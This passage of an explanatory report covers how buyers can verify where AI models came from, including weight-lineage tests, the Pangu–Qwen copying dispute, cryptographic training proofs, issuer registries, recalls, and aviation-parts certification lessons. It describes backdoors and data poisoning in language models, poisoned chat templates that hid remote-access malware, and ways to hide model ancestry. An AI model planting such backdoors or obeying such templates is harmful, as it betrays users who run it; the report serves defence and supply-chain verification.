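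Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turn this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. A simple version measures how similar two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of the first model and measures again. Doing this 999 times gives 1,000 scores, including the original. If the models are unrelated, the original score is no more likely than any other to be the highest, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The false-alarm rate is therefore exact, whatever data the models were trained on. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the paired units' positions agree.

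Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, including 12 fine-tunes of it. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One fine-tune, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 had. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

This test is reliable only if nobody is trying to hide anything, because a company could shuffle the units itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that lines up the units of the two models before comparing them. It also works on models with different designs, and it identified which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. Its false-alarm rate is no longer mathematically exact, although the results for 141 unrelated pairs looked as expected.

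### Error rates

Some tests need only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether two models' outputs agree more than those of unrelated models normally do. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were in fact derived. A customer of an online service like Cursor's, who has no weights to examine, could use a test like this, but the largest models in the trials had 4 billion weights. Anyone who screens mostly unrelated models should also expect a larger share of the flags to be false.

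Tests that use the weights do better. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares its own method, MDIR, with four others on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. The last column shows how many related pairs each method found when set to raise false alarms for 1 percent of unrelated pairs.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found |
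|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the weights would respond to further training | 37.4% |
| REEF | Activity inside the models on the same inputs | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of certain weight tables | 94.3% |
| PDF | How widely the weights are spread in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | The tables that turn tokens into numbers | 100% |

MDIR finds the rotation that best aligns the two models' tables. For unrelated models, this rotation is essentially random. For related models, it comes close to leaving the columns in place or only reordering them. Adding random noise did not hide the relationship. Zhang and Goldstein added enough noise to one model's table to cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 54 percent to 26 percent, about what guessing would give, and the match kept more than 99 percent of its strength.

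A match means that two models share a starting point. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when trained on different text, but models that shared only the text did not. A match doesn't show which model came first. If the tax model matches the laboratory's checkpoint, both could descend from a third model that neither party has mentioned.

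Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a buyer who compares one model with 1,000 possible base models should expect about ten false matches. It is safer to test only the base model named in the bill of materials, or to demand a far stronger result before accusing anyone.

### Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), that accused Huawei of building Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from its Chinese rival Alibaba. Pangu is a "mixture of experts", a model that holds many alternative sets of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can make such a model by copying the weights of a smaller ordinary one into it and continuing the training, which they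 call upcycling. The paper alleged that Huawei had upcycled Qwen.

Yoon and colleagues got their evidence from the PDF method. Each layer of a language model has four tables of attention weights, which help the model relate the words in a passage to one another. They calculated the standard deviation of each table's numbers, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. They plotted this figure from the first layer to the last to get a curve for each kind of table, then measured how closely the curves of two models agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927 on average, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also agreed closely for several models with known ancestry, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model of its own.

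Huawei denied the accusation on July 5. Its research lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to The Decoder, Huawei insisted that it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. In TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei's statement said that the model had drawn on other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can run its own weights with somebody else's code, so the notice doesn't show whether Huawei copied the weights.

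The score of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, applied the same method to many pairs of models whose relationship is known. Their results put the Pangu score in context:

| Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|
| 27 pairs of independently trained models | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| 20 pairs of a base model and its fine-tune | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 |

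Five of the 27 independent pairs scored above 0.927, and the highest score, 0.956, was for Llama 2 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If about one unrelated pair in five looks this similar, the score should raise the odds that Huawei copied Qwen by a factor of about five at most. This estimate is rough because the 27 pairs involve only eight models. The method may have done so well on LeaFBench because, as the table shows, fine-tunes score almost exactly 1 and are easy to separate from everything else. Pangu's score is consistent with either copying or independent training. Huawei said it had trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, and that much training might have lowered the score of a Qwen descendant well below 1.

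Early checkpoints would be better evidence. If Huawei had upcycled Qwen, Pangu should resemble it most at the start of training, so Huawei could answer the charge by releasing a checkpoint from the first days along with its training record. Upstage ended its dispute in a similar way. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models of unclear origin in their February 2026 version.

Very little is known about the accusers. Their paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. These problems matter less than they would for a signed document, because anyone with both models' weights can repeat the calculation.

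### Training on another model's answers

The software company could also have used the laboratory's model without copying any weights, by sending its 50,000 tax questions to the laboratory's online service and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a model made this way as independent, because its weights started from their own random numbers. So a clean result on a test of the weights rules out a copied checkpoint, but not distillation.

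A model's answers can contain traces of another model. Zhang and Goldstein mention that in 2024 people suspected Llama3-V of being a copy of MiniCPM, a Chinese model. Testing it with rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, proved useful, presumably because few other models could read them. But a shared rare ability could come from copied weights, distillation or the same training data. Common abilities are even less informative, because models with different origins often give nearly the same answer to open-ended questions.

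Records are likely to provide better evidence of distillation. The laboratory's logs might show an account that sent 50,000 tax questions in a week. A collection log for the company's dataset should record which model wrote each answer, and the European Union asks providers to name such models in their training summaries. If a company keeps no log and leaves the model out of its summary, a buyer may have no reliable way to find out.

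### Replaying a training run

The software company could instead prove what it did by letting somebody replay parts of the training. Researchers proposed this method, called proof of learning, in 2021. They expected that faking convincing checkpoints would take at least as much work as honest training, so nobody would gain by it. Over the next two years, other researchers showed that a cheat could do it with less work by exploiting the small mismatches that a checker has to accept. Proof of learning is now mainly a starting point for stricter methods.

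Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one such test in 2023. The trainer commits in advance to the random numbers used at the start and to the order of the data, which makes it much harder to invent a training history afterwards. The checker then relies on the fact that language models tend to do slightly better on text they have just learned from. A checkpoint saved right after questions 10,001 to 11,000 should do a little better on those than on the next thousand. If the company trained on something else at that point, this advantage will be missing.

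These checks are better at finding large substitutions than small additions, since 250 poisoned documents scattered through a long training run would barely change the model's performance on everything else. The checker also needs access to the checkpoints and the data, and a laboratory that regards both as trade secrets will probably refuse.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the laboratory keep its weights and data secret. The laboratory first publishes a commitment to them, which, like a hash, fixes the numbers without revealing them. The laboratory then proves that the committed numbers satisfy the equations that make up the training.

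Checking such a proof can take far less work than the training did. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers, which is simple to check. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer, a checker can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, multiply it by the second table and then by the first, and compare the result with the claimed answer multiplied by the same column. That takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost certainly fail. Proof systems for models use more complex versions of this check that also hide the numbers.

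Producing the proof is the slow part. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. A training run has thousands or millions of steps. Liang and colleagues say that proving every step for a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

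Fine-tuning is easier to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* both prove LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds almost 17 million weights, LoRA at its "rank 8" setting trains only 65,536 new ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 16.8 seconds of proving time for each step of 2,048 tokens at this setting. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

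At that speed, a proof might be practical for the software company. If each tax question and its answer take 200 tokens, one pass through all 50,000 would take about 4,900 steps, or 23 hours to prove. The real time would depend on the size of the model and the company's hardware. At the same speed, proving the laboratory's original training on, say, 3 trillion tokens would take almost 800 years on one machine, and the laboratory could not use the LoRA shortcut. Hardware attestation slows training by only about a tenth, so it is more realistic for large runs if the buyer trusts the chip makers.

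Liang and colleagues avoid the cost by proving something else. Their system, published in October 2026, ignores how the trainer made the model and proves how well the finished model performs. For the tax model it would work like this:

1. The examiner and the company agree on the model's design and on how to score it.
2. The company commits to its weights.
3. The examiner picks the test questions, which the company has not seen.
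4. The company runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports.

The examiner never sees the weights, and the company cannot adjust them to suit the questions. On passages of 512 tokens, generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations in the model, so a complete proof would presumably take longer. The system uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the score strictly applies only to that copy.

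This could support the claim that the tax model answers 82 percent of an examination correctly, even if the company keeps the weights secret. It is much less useful for checking claims about the training data. An auditor who suspects that the company trained on a client's letter could submit the letter and get a proven measure of how well the model predicts its words. If the model predicts them unusually well, it has probably memorized the letter. An ordinary result would not show whether the company trained on the letter, because a model can learn from a letter without memorizing it.

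## Deciding who may issue papers and withdrawing false ones

Few buyers will rebuild a quantized file or run a lineage test on every model they use. Most will rely on somebody else's opinion of the issuer, as AOG's customers did. Transonic Aviation Consultants, a Florida company, said it had reviewed and accredited AOG in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Aircraft-Parts accreditor of AOG exits business, FAA says*. Zamora Yrala had started making his own certificates in April 2020, before that review.

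Transonic was one of four organizations that the FAA accepted as auditors of parts dealers. In January 2024, about five months after the scandal broke, FAA staff watched it carry out two audits and concluded that it did not fully follow the program's procedures, according to the FAA's *Removal of Transonic Aviation Consultants from Advisory Circular (AC) 00-56B*. Within days Transonic told the agency that it could no longer comply, stopped work and left the program. The FAA removed it from the list of accepted auditors in April. The notice does not mention AOG, so the timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

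The FAA let dealers keep their Transonic accreditations until the accreditations expired or January 24, 2025, whichever came first. It recommended no action to anyone who owned parts from those dealers. The extra time was fair to honest dealers, who had paid for their audits and needed to find another auditor. But for up to a year, a buyer could rely on an accreditation from an auditor that the FAA had found deficient.

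### What a dealer's accreditation covers

The FAA does not license parts dealers. When the industry debated licensing in the 1990s, people guessed there were about 2,000 dealers worldwide, and the FAA had no prospect of getting the funding to regulate even a fraction of them, according to a column in the Aviation Suppliers Association's *CAVU Café*. In 1996 the agency instead set up a voluntary program in which private organizations audit dealers. Buyers have a reason to prefer accredited dealers, because the FAA treats buying from one as a mitigating circumstance if the buyer later gets into trouble over a bad part.

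The fullest description is a draft revision of the program's rules, the FAA's *Voluntary Industry Distributor Accreditation Program*. An auditor reads the dealer's quality manual and visits its premises to see whether staff follow it. The accreditation lasts up to three years, with at least one further audit in between, and the dealer pays for everything. The dealer must inspect incoming goods, separate suspect parts from the rest, control copies of documents, destroy scrap and pass recall notices to customers. It must also hold a suitable document for each part:

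| Goods | What the dealer must receive |
|---|---|
| Standard parts | A certificate of conformity from the producer or the seller |
| New parts from an approved US manufacturer, with a release certificate or the required marking | The certificate or the marking |
| New parts from an approved US manufacturer, without a release certificate | The seller's certified statement of what they are and their condition |
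| Used parts that nobody has released for service | The seller's certified statement, with a description such as "as-is" |

None of the 24 elements in the draft requires a dealer to ask the named manufacturer whether it issued the document, and AOG had a document for everything it sold. The draft does call for a process to handle duplicate certificates, which might have caught Zamora Yrala's reuse of forms if someone other than him had run it. It also says auditors should see records of which employees may make decisions about quality. If AOG was already using the names "Michael Smith" and "David Stevens" in 2021 and an auditor had asked to meet either person, AOG would have had trouble arranging it.

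A dealer counts as accredited once it appears in a public database, which the Aviation Suppliers Association, itself an accreditor, runs for the FAA. To be listed, a dealer sends in a letter and a copy of its accreditor's certificate. The association's *FAA AC 00-56 Accredited Companies* lists no step for confirming the certificate with the accreditor, though staff may do so anyway. Someone who can forge a release certificate can presumably forge this one too. Under the draft, an accreditor has five business days to report that it has revoked an accreditation, and the database manager then has ten days to delete the entry, so a dealer could remain listed for more than two weeks after losing its accreditation.

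In August 2026 the association still listed the 2015 rules, as amended in April 2024, as the current version. The amendment moved the list of acceptable accreditors out of the rules, and it is now on a web page, where the FAA can presumably change it faster. In an FAA presentation, Hiles attributed the move to "recent industry issues". The draft would also let FAA staff accompany a new accreditor on its first five audits. China is taking a stricter approach to used parts from abroad and requires compliance with a registry by December 2026, according to AirPro News' *CAAC Opens Regulated Pathway For Overseas USM To China* (2026).

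### The Coalition's 13 recommendations

Airbus, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Safran, three American airlines and the repair company StandardAero formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition to keep unapproved parts out of the industry. In October 2024 it published 13 recommendations in three groups, according to GE Aerospace's *Coalition Delivers Report to Help Prevent Future Unapproved Parts from Entering Aviation* (2024). Companies were supposed to carry out five of them within two years. GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) summarizes the progress report that followed in September 2025. The table sorts the progress report's findings by group and adds how each measure might have affected AOG.

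| Group | Progress by September 2025 | Likely effect on AOG |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of vendors | 90% of respondents use suppliers that meet voluntary standards. Accreditors now check competence as well as records, and are starting to share warnings with installers | Little from accreditation alone, because AOG had it. A competence check might have exposed the invented staff |
| Digital documents and signatures | 70% have taken action toward digital certificates or other checking tools, and the other 30% intend to | Large, if customers had also refused scans |
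| Traceability of parts | Companies share methods for controlling scrap | Unknown, because nobody knows where AOG got its parts |

Nearly 90 percent of respondents had also improved their training or were doing so.

These percentages probably overstate the industry's progress. The respondents were "Coalition members and others in the industry", and GE Aerospace doesn't say how many there were. Companies that helped write the recommendations are more likely than most to follow them. The 90 percent figure also measures the wrong thing, since TAP would have counted toward it even while buying washers from AOG. A company can also "take action" toward digital certificates without adopting them, for example by appointing a committee.

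GE Aerospace was more specific, and said it would give its repair shops a tool that checks the identity, employment and authority of the person who signed a certificate. This check would have caught the certificate for TAP's dampers, but it would not catch an altered copy of a genuine certificate, because the inspector is real. GE Aerospace also uses AI to check whether the entries on a form are valid and match other records. This is more likely to catch alterations if those records include the issuer's copy.

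The two-year period for the first five recommendations ended in October 2026. In November, the Coalition's working groups were still making progress on accreditation, document traceability and electronic certificates, according to Aviation Week's *Working Groups Advance Parts Integrity Work*.

### Why electronic certificates spread slowly

The FAA has allowed electronic release certificates since 2009. Fourteen years later, an airline industry survey found that 72 percent of aircraft operators and 60 percent of repair organizations always used paper, according to IATA's *Adopting Aircraft Electronic Records* (2024). The survey rightly counted a scan of a paper form as paper, because a scan is as easy to doctor as the original. It left out manufacturers, who issue the first certificate for every new part, and gave small repair shops the same weight as large ones.

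IATA, the airlines' trade association, mentions several obstacles to moving to electronic records. Regulators differ, and almost half of the operators in a related survey had had difficulties with their own regulator over digital data. Companies need common definitions and formats before their systems can exchange records. In the same survey, 72 percent used general office software for their records, and only 27 percent used software from a customer, supplier or other business partner. The move also costs money up front, and a company with older aircraft or partners that still use paper has to run paper and electronic systems side by side for years.

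The last problem reinforces itself, because a dealer gains little from an electronic certificate if the next buyer wants paper, and the buyer has no reason to change while most parts arrive with paper. Regulators are also still revising their guidance. The repair stations' association, ARSA, has commented on a draft FAA circular about electronic signatures and records.

Model publishers have an advantage here because their products are files, and a signature can be distributed with them. But they face the same problem, because a publisher gains little from signing while few customers check signatures. A large buyer could change this by refusing all unsigned models starting on a stated date, including those from familiar publishers.

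### A list of recognized model issuers

To check the tax model's signature, a buyer needs to know which account the software company signs with. Today the buyer collects this information one publisher at a time. A shared registry could hold it, and its entries could be modeled on those in the dealer database.

| Entry | For the software company | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and web domain | As in the company register | Lookalike names |
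| Hub account | Name and permanent account number | Strangers who take over abandoned names |
| Signing identity | The account and the service that verifies it | Valid signatures by somebody else |
| Scope | May sign fine-tunes and their test scores | Claims the issuer is in no position to make |
| Contact for confirmation | A telephone number and address that the registry has checked | Contact details invented by a forger |
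| Dates | Recognized from, and until | Papers signed after a theft or removal |
| Evidence | Who checked the entry, when and how | Forged applications |

The scope of each issuer's authority deserves more attention than it gets. An aircraft repair station may release its repairs but cannot certify new parts it did not make. Similarly, a registry could recognize the volunteer as a careful quantizer without treating the volunteer's word as evidence about the laboratory's training data.

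The registry should get its evidence directly from whoever vouches for the issuer, not from a certificate the applicant sends. It should also record changes in a transparency log, so that a corrupt administrator could not replace the software company's key without being noticed.

When the registry removes an issuer, it has to decide what happens to the papers that issuer has already issued, as the FAA did with Transonic. The decision should depend on why the issuer was removed. If the issuer simply closed down, its old papers can remain valid. If someone stole its key on a known date, buyers should reject anything signed after that date. If the issuer lied, buyers need to recheck all its earlier claims, because earlier lies may have gone undetected.

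### Confirmation, and audits of the auditors

In some cases a person still needs to ask the issuer directly, such as when a model comes with an unsigned card or the buyer suspects a stolen key. The buyer should use the contact in the registry, send the issuer the hashes of both the paper and the model, and ask whether they match the issuer's records. Asking only whether the issuer released version 2 would not show that the buyer's copy is genuine, just as a factory can confirm a certificate's tracking number without confirming the rest of the certificate.

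GE Aerospace's three checks also apply well to models. Identity is the account that signed the model. Employment means that the engineer using that account still works for the publisher, which matters if the publisher forgets to close old accounts. Authority means that the engineer is allowed to release models, which having an account at the publisher doesn't prove.

Some issuers will be auditors, who certify that a model scored 82 percent or that a training record is complete. Standards bodies have started to regulate such work. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organizations should manage their AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the companies that certify organizations to that standard. This resembles the accreditation of parts dealers and has the same weakness, since an organization can be certified for sound management without anyone testing a particular model.

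An overseer can learn more by testing the auditors. Suppose it secretly sends an auditor five models, each with a known defect, and the auditor skips half of the checks at random. Each defect has an even chance of being missed, so the auditor has a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five. The FAA could test parts accreditors in a similar way by sending them to a warehouse where it had planted forged certificates. It observed Transonic openly instead and still found faults, although people usually behave better when an inspector is present.

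The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to fix. Dealers choose and pay their accreditors, so an accreditor that fails too many of them may lose business. Evaluators hired by AI developers face the same pressure. A registry could reduce it by collecting the fees and assigning the auditor itself, though developers would probably object to opening their systems to a company they had not chosen.

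### Reporting a bad model

TAP could report its suspect certificates to Safran and the CAA, which could warn the whole industry. It is less obvious where to report a sabotaged model. The hub can take the page down, the publisher can warn its customers, and a security company can write a blog post, but none of them reaches everyone who has the file.

Ordinary software has a better system. The TanStack advisory listed the affected versions in a public database that scanning programs read automatically. A similar advisory for a model would need to identify it by hash, because names can change hands and many publishers don't number their versions. Hubs already do some of this work. Google, for example, scans daily for abandoned models. In Europe, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but such a report is little use to the accountant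 unless the office publishes the hash.

A public channel will also attract false reports. Upstage's accuser apologized within days, but if a report could trigger an immediate recall, a competitor could do a lot of damage in that time. Publishing reports in two stages would be safer. Cautious buyers would quarantine a model marked "under investigation", as TAP did with its parts, and hubs would remove it once the report was marked "confirmed". The accused publisher should have a chance to respond before confirmation and a fixed time to appeal afterwards; the FAA's draft gives a removed accreditor 30 days.

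### How a recall would run

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in the laboratory's checkpoint, and the laboratory confirms it.

1. The laboratory signs a notice with the hash of every version of the checkpoint it published, a description of the harm and a test for it. If the laboratory itself is the suspect, somebody else has to issue the notice.
2. Hubs stop distributing files with those hashes but keep a copy for investigators.
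3. Buyers search their disks for the hashes, and search their bills of materials for models that list the checkpoint as an ancestor.
4. The software company tests its fine-tune and publishes a signed answer: affected, not affected or not yet known.
5. If the fine-tune is affected, the company issues its own notice with its own hashes. The volunteer then does the same for the quantized copy, and so on down the family.

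Unlike a recall of washers, this process repeats its last step. The laboratory cannot identify descendants by hash in its notice, so each publisher along the way has to act.

Publishers of fine-tunes need the trigger to run the test in the first step and find out whether the backdoor survived, but anyone who learns the trigger can use it against models still in service. The laboratory could give it to registered publishers a week before everyone else, which is another use for a registry with working contact details. With thousands of publishers on the list, though, the trigger would probably leak before the week was over.

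Recalling a dataset is harder, because nobody can easily remove data from a trained model. In December 2023 LAION withdrew its image list LAION-5B after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it. It released a cleaned version the following August. Anyone could switch to the new list, but publishers of models trained on the old one could only test, retrain or withdraw them. A dataset notice should also give the hash of each bad item, so that people who have copied part of the dataset into their own can search for it. The hash won't match if they have resized the picture or reformatted the text.

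### Where a recall breaks

Undeclared ancestry is the biggest gap. If 60 percent of publishers name a model's immediate parent and none name earlier ancestors, a search down from the bad checkpoint would find 60 percent of its direct fine-tunes, 36 percent of the quantized copies made from those, and only 22 percent of models one step further away, because every link in the chain has to be declared. These figures assume that publishers' habits are independent. The simplest remedy is for every bill of materials to list all known ancestors, so that one publisher's failure to declare a model's parent doesn't hide all the models descended from it.

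A hub could also use a lineage test to look for undeclared descendants, because it holds the weights. Across Hugging Face's 2.75 million models, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean around 27,500 wrong flags, so the hub would need a much stricter threshold or a second test for flagged models. The search seems well worth doing when a popular model has a confirmed backdoor, though it would miss models that companies keep on their own servers.

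Copies on computers without a network connection are another gap. Transport Canada could list by number the A220s that might have bad pylon links, and airlines have to obey its order, but nobody keeps a list of laptops that run the tax model. The accountant's program could check a signed list of recalled hashes each time it starts, and an isolated site could import the list every month. The program should warn the user when its list is out of date, since an attacker may be blocking the new one. Refusing to start with an outdated list would be safer, but it would let whoever controls the list switch off models that people downloaded to prevent such outside control.

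Governments can enforce only part of a withdrawal. The EU's AI Office can demand that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusal. The provider can delete its own page but cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded and changed.

### The case against gatekeepers

Many developers of open models would object to most of this. Anyone can publish a model today, including students, hobbyists and people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A registry with fees and audits would favor large companies, which could help write its rules and keep out competitors. Governments could press it to drop publishers they disliked. It would also attract attackers, because an intruder who controlled it could make a malicious signer look official everywhere at once.

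The objectors can also point to AOG, whose accreditation gave customers a reason to stop asking questions. They can add that if the FAA could not afford to supervise 2,000 dealers, nobody will examine millions of models.

A registry of issuers can record that a certain key belongs to a certain publisher without having to examine models or give permission to publish. An anonymous publisher can register a pseudonym and build a record under it. There are far fewer serious publishers than models, and checking a key costs much less than auditing a company. Several registries could compete, so that a publisher removed from one for political reasons could stay on another.

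This answers the complaint about permission better than the one about power. Browser makers don't license websites, yet a site whose certificate they reject loses most of its visitors. If the main hubs and the programs that run models all adopted the same list by default, a student left off it would be in a similar position. This risk seems manageable if programs let users choose their lists and, by default, show a plain warning about unlisted publishers instead of blocking them. A hospital could still refuse every model from outside its chosen list, and the student could keep publishing for people willing to run the checks themselves.

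## Comparing the schemes on one offered model

Until registries and recalls like these exist, each buyer has to decide alone whether a model's documents are good enough. This section follows one such decision. The companies, model and test results are invented, but the findings of named researchers are real.

A company that supplies hospital software wants a model that turns a doctor's notes into a discharge letter, including the list of medicines the patient should take. A seller offers one, saying it fine-tuned a laboratory's open 8-billion-weight model on 20,000 pairs of anonymized notes and letters from a data company, then made a 4-bit quantized copy. The copy comes with a signature, a build record, a bill of materials, a model card and a dataset summary.

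### Seven checks in order of cost

The times in the table are rough estimates of how long the buyer's own work takes. Passing any check before the last means only that the next one is worth doing.

| Check | Estimated effort | Go on if | Reject if | Ask the seller if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected signer | 15 minutes | The seller's known account signed the files | Another account signed them | There is no signature |
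| File hashes | 30 minutes | Every file matches | A file still differs after a second download | The manifest omits a file |
| Agreement between papers | 1 hour | Names, hashes and dates agree | The seller cannot explain a contradiction | An entry is missing |
| Confirmation by the laboratory | 1 hour, plus days of waiting | The laboratory published a checkpoint with that hash | It did not, or has withdrawn it | The laboratory does not reply |
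| Lineage test | 2 hours | The model clearly matches the laboratory's | It clearly matches a different base model | The result is unclear |
| Re-derivation of the 4-bit file | 2 days | The weights match exactly | They differ although all inputs and settings are the same | They differ and a setting is unknown |
| Sampling of the training data | 100 hours | The sample contains nothing suspicious | Somebody has clearly planted an item | Items contain careless errors |

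The buyer takes the seller's signing account from the contract and gives it to the checking program. The build record has a signer too. GitHub's manual page for *gh attestation verify*, a tool that checks such records, tells users to validate the identity of the automated process that produced the record, so the buyer asks the seller which process to expect.

The matching hashes show only that the buyer has the files the seller signed, so the buyer also looks inside the model file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five quantized models with malicious chat templates, which had 2,428 downloads by November 27. Two of them also had a hidden program, stored after the weights, that lets an attacker control a Windows computer. The template made the model start every reply with a command to run this program. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would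 not reveal such a program, so the buyer reads the template and checks that nothing follows the weights.

The model card reports a correct list of medicines in 93 percent of test letters, but the buyer compares the papers and finds that the hash beside this score belongs to the full-precision fine-tune. The seller repeats the test on the 4-bit copy and gets 91 percent. The bill of materials also lacks a hash for the dataset, so the seller adds one. Erfan and colleagues found that incomplete bills are common, so an omission like this is weak evidence of dishonesty.

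Before spending days on a rebuild, the buyer tries the model on a few of its own cases. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven of them failed almost every programming task. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched exactly, so the quantization itself had ruined them and nobody had corrupted the files. All seven models had at most 4 billion weights, stored at fewer than 4 bits per weight, so the buyer's copy is less likely to have this fault. A short test is still worthwhile because it took only about 30 seconds per file.

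The laboratory confirms the hash of its checkpoint. If a laboratory signs its releases and states which account the signature should come from, as IBM does for Granite, the buyer does not need to email it. Either way, the laboratory can vouch only for its own checkpoint and does not know whether the seller used it.

### What the costly checks add

The lineage test addresses that question. The tool in *modelDNA* reads samples of the weights over the internet, usually 100 to 300 megabytes, and takes about two minutes on a laptop. The buyer spends most of the two hours setting it up and interpreting the result. In one trial, a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its true parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent, though that is a small test.

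Even if the match is clear, the seller might have done no medical training, because at 4 bits the tool cannot reliably distinguish a light fine-tune from a plain quantized copy. The buyer can look for this by giving the same cases to the laboratory's own model. The seller might also have started from a competitor's medical fine-tune of the laboratory's model, which would match too. *Witness Overlap* (2026) distinguishes parent from child by comparing both with other members of the family. It got all 37 parent-child directions right for models stored at 8 bits, but those models had at most about a billion weights.

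If the seller offered the model only as an online service, the buyer would have to compare answers. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independent medical models may answer alike because they do the same job. The buyer should therefore include other medical models in the comparison to see how much agreement is normal.

For the rebuild, the seller lends the buyer the full-precision fine-tune and the calibration file, and states the exact settings. The rebuilt weights match the offered ones exactly. A near match would not have been enough, because a tiny edit can change a model's answers. Liu and Tsai changed one small part of a model by the smallest possible steps, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical measures detected the change. A similar edit might reverse an instruction about a medicine.

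The last check is to read some of the training data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger. At every dataset size they tried, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80 percent of the time. If 50 of the seller's 20,000 pairs are bad, the buyer needs about 1,200 random checks for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one. At five minutes each, the checks take a doctor 100 hours, and he or she still has to recognize the bad pair. In this example, the doctor finds nothing suspicious.

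The buyer accepts the model for a trial in which a doctor approves every letter. The buyer records the hash of the accepted file, and the seller must submit any update to the same checks.

### Six dishonest versions of the offer

If somebody with access to the download site changed the chat template so that every letter recommended one brand of painkiller, the altered file would fail the hash check. A new manifest signed by the intruder would fail the signer check. An altered model card would get past both checks if the seller had left the card out of the manifest.

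An impostor with a name one letter away from the seller's fails the first check, because the buyer has the right name from the contract. An invented company is harder to catch, because it imitates no real company and its signature comes from the account the buyer expects. Before signing a contract, the buyer needs outside evidence that the company is real, such as earlier customers.

If the seller sends last year's model with this year's papers, checking the hashes will reveal the mistake. A test score is easier to attach to the wrong file because a model card may not include a hash. The 93 percent score in the honest offer was a mild case of this, and the buyer caught it by comparing the papers.

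The seller might instead repeat somebody else's lie. Suppose it downloaded the base model from a page labeled as a copy of the laboratory's checkpoint, but somebody had altered the weights. The seller honestly records the altered checkpoint's hash in all its papers, so the papers agree with one another. The first sign of trouble is the laboratory's reply that it does not recognize the hash. The lineage test would probably have passed the model, because slightly altered weights still resemble the originals. A lie by the data company, for example that hospitals had agreed to the sale of their notes, could pass all seven checks, and the buyer would have to call the hospitals to discover it.

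An intruder who hijacks the seller's computers and changes the weights during quantization gets a valid signature and a build record that names the right process, as the TanStack attacker did. The first check to detect the change is the buyer's rebuild on a clean computer, which doesn't match the seller's weights. If the intruder instead adds poisoned examples during fine-tuning, the rebuild matches because the full-precision weights already contain the backdoor.

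When the seller lies, whether the schemes catch it depends on what the lie is about. The lineage test should expose a false base model, and the rebuild exposes a 4-bit file made from some other fine-tune. The buyer can check a claimed test score by rerunning the test. But the model would pass every check if the seller also trained on 3,000 private letters, left them out of every paper, and handed over only the 20,000 permitted pairs.

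### Fakes that pass every check

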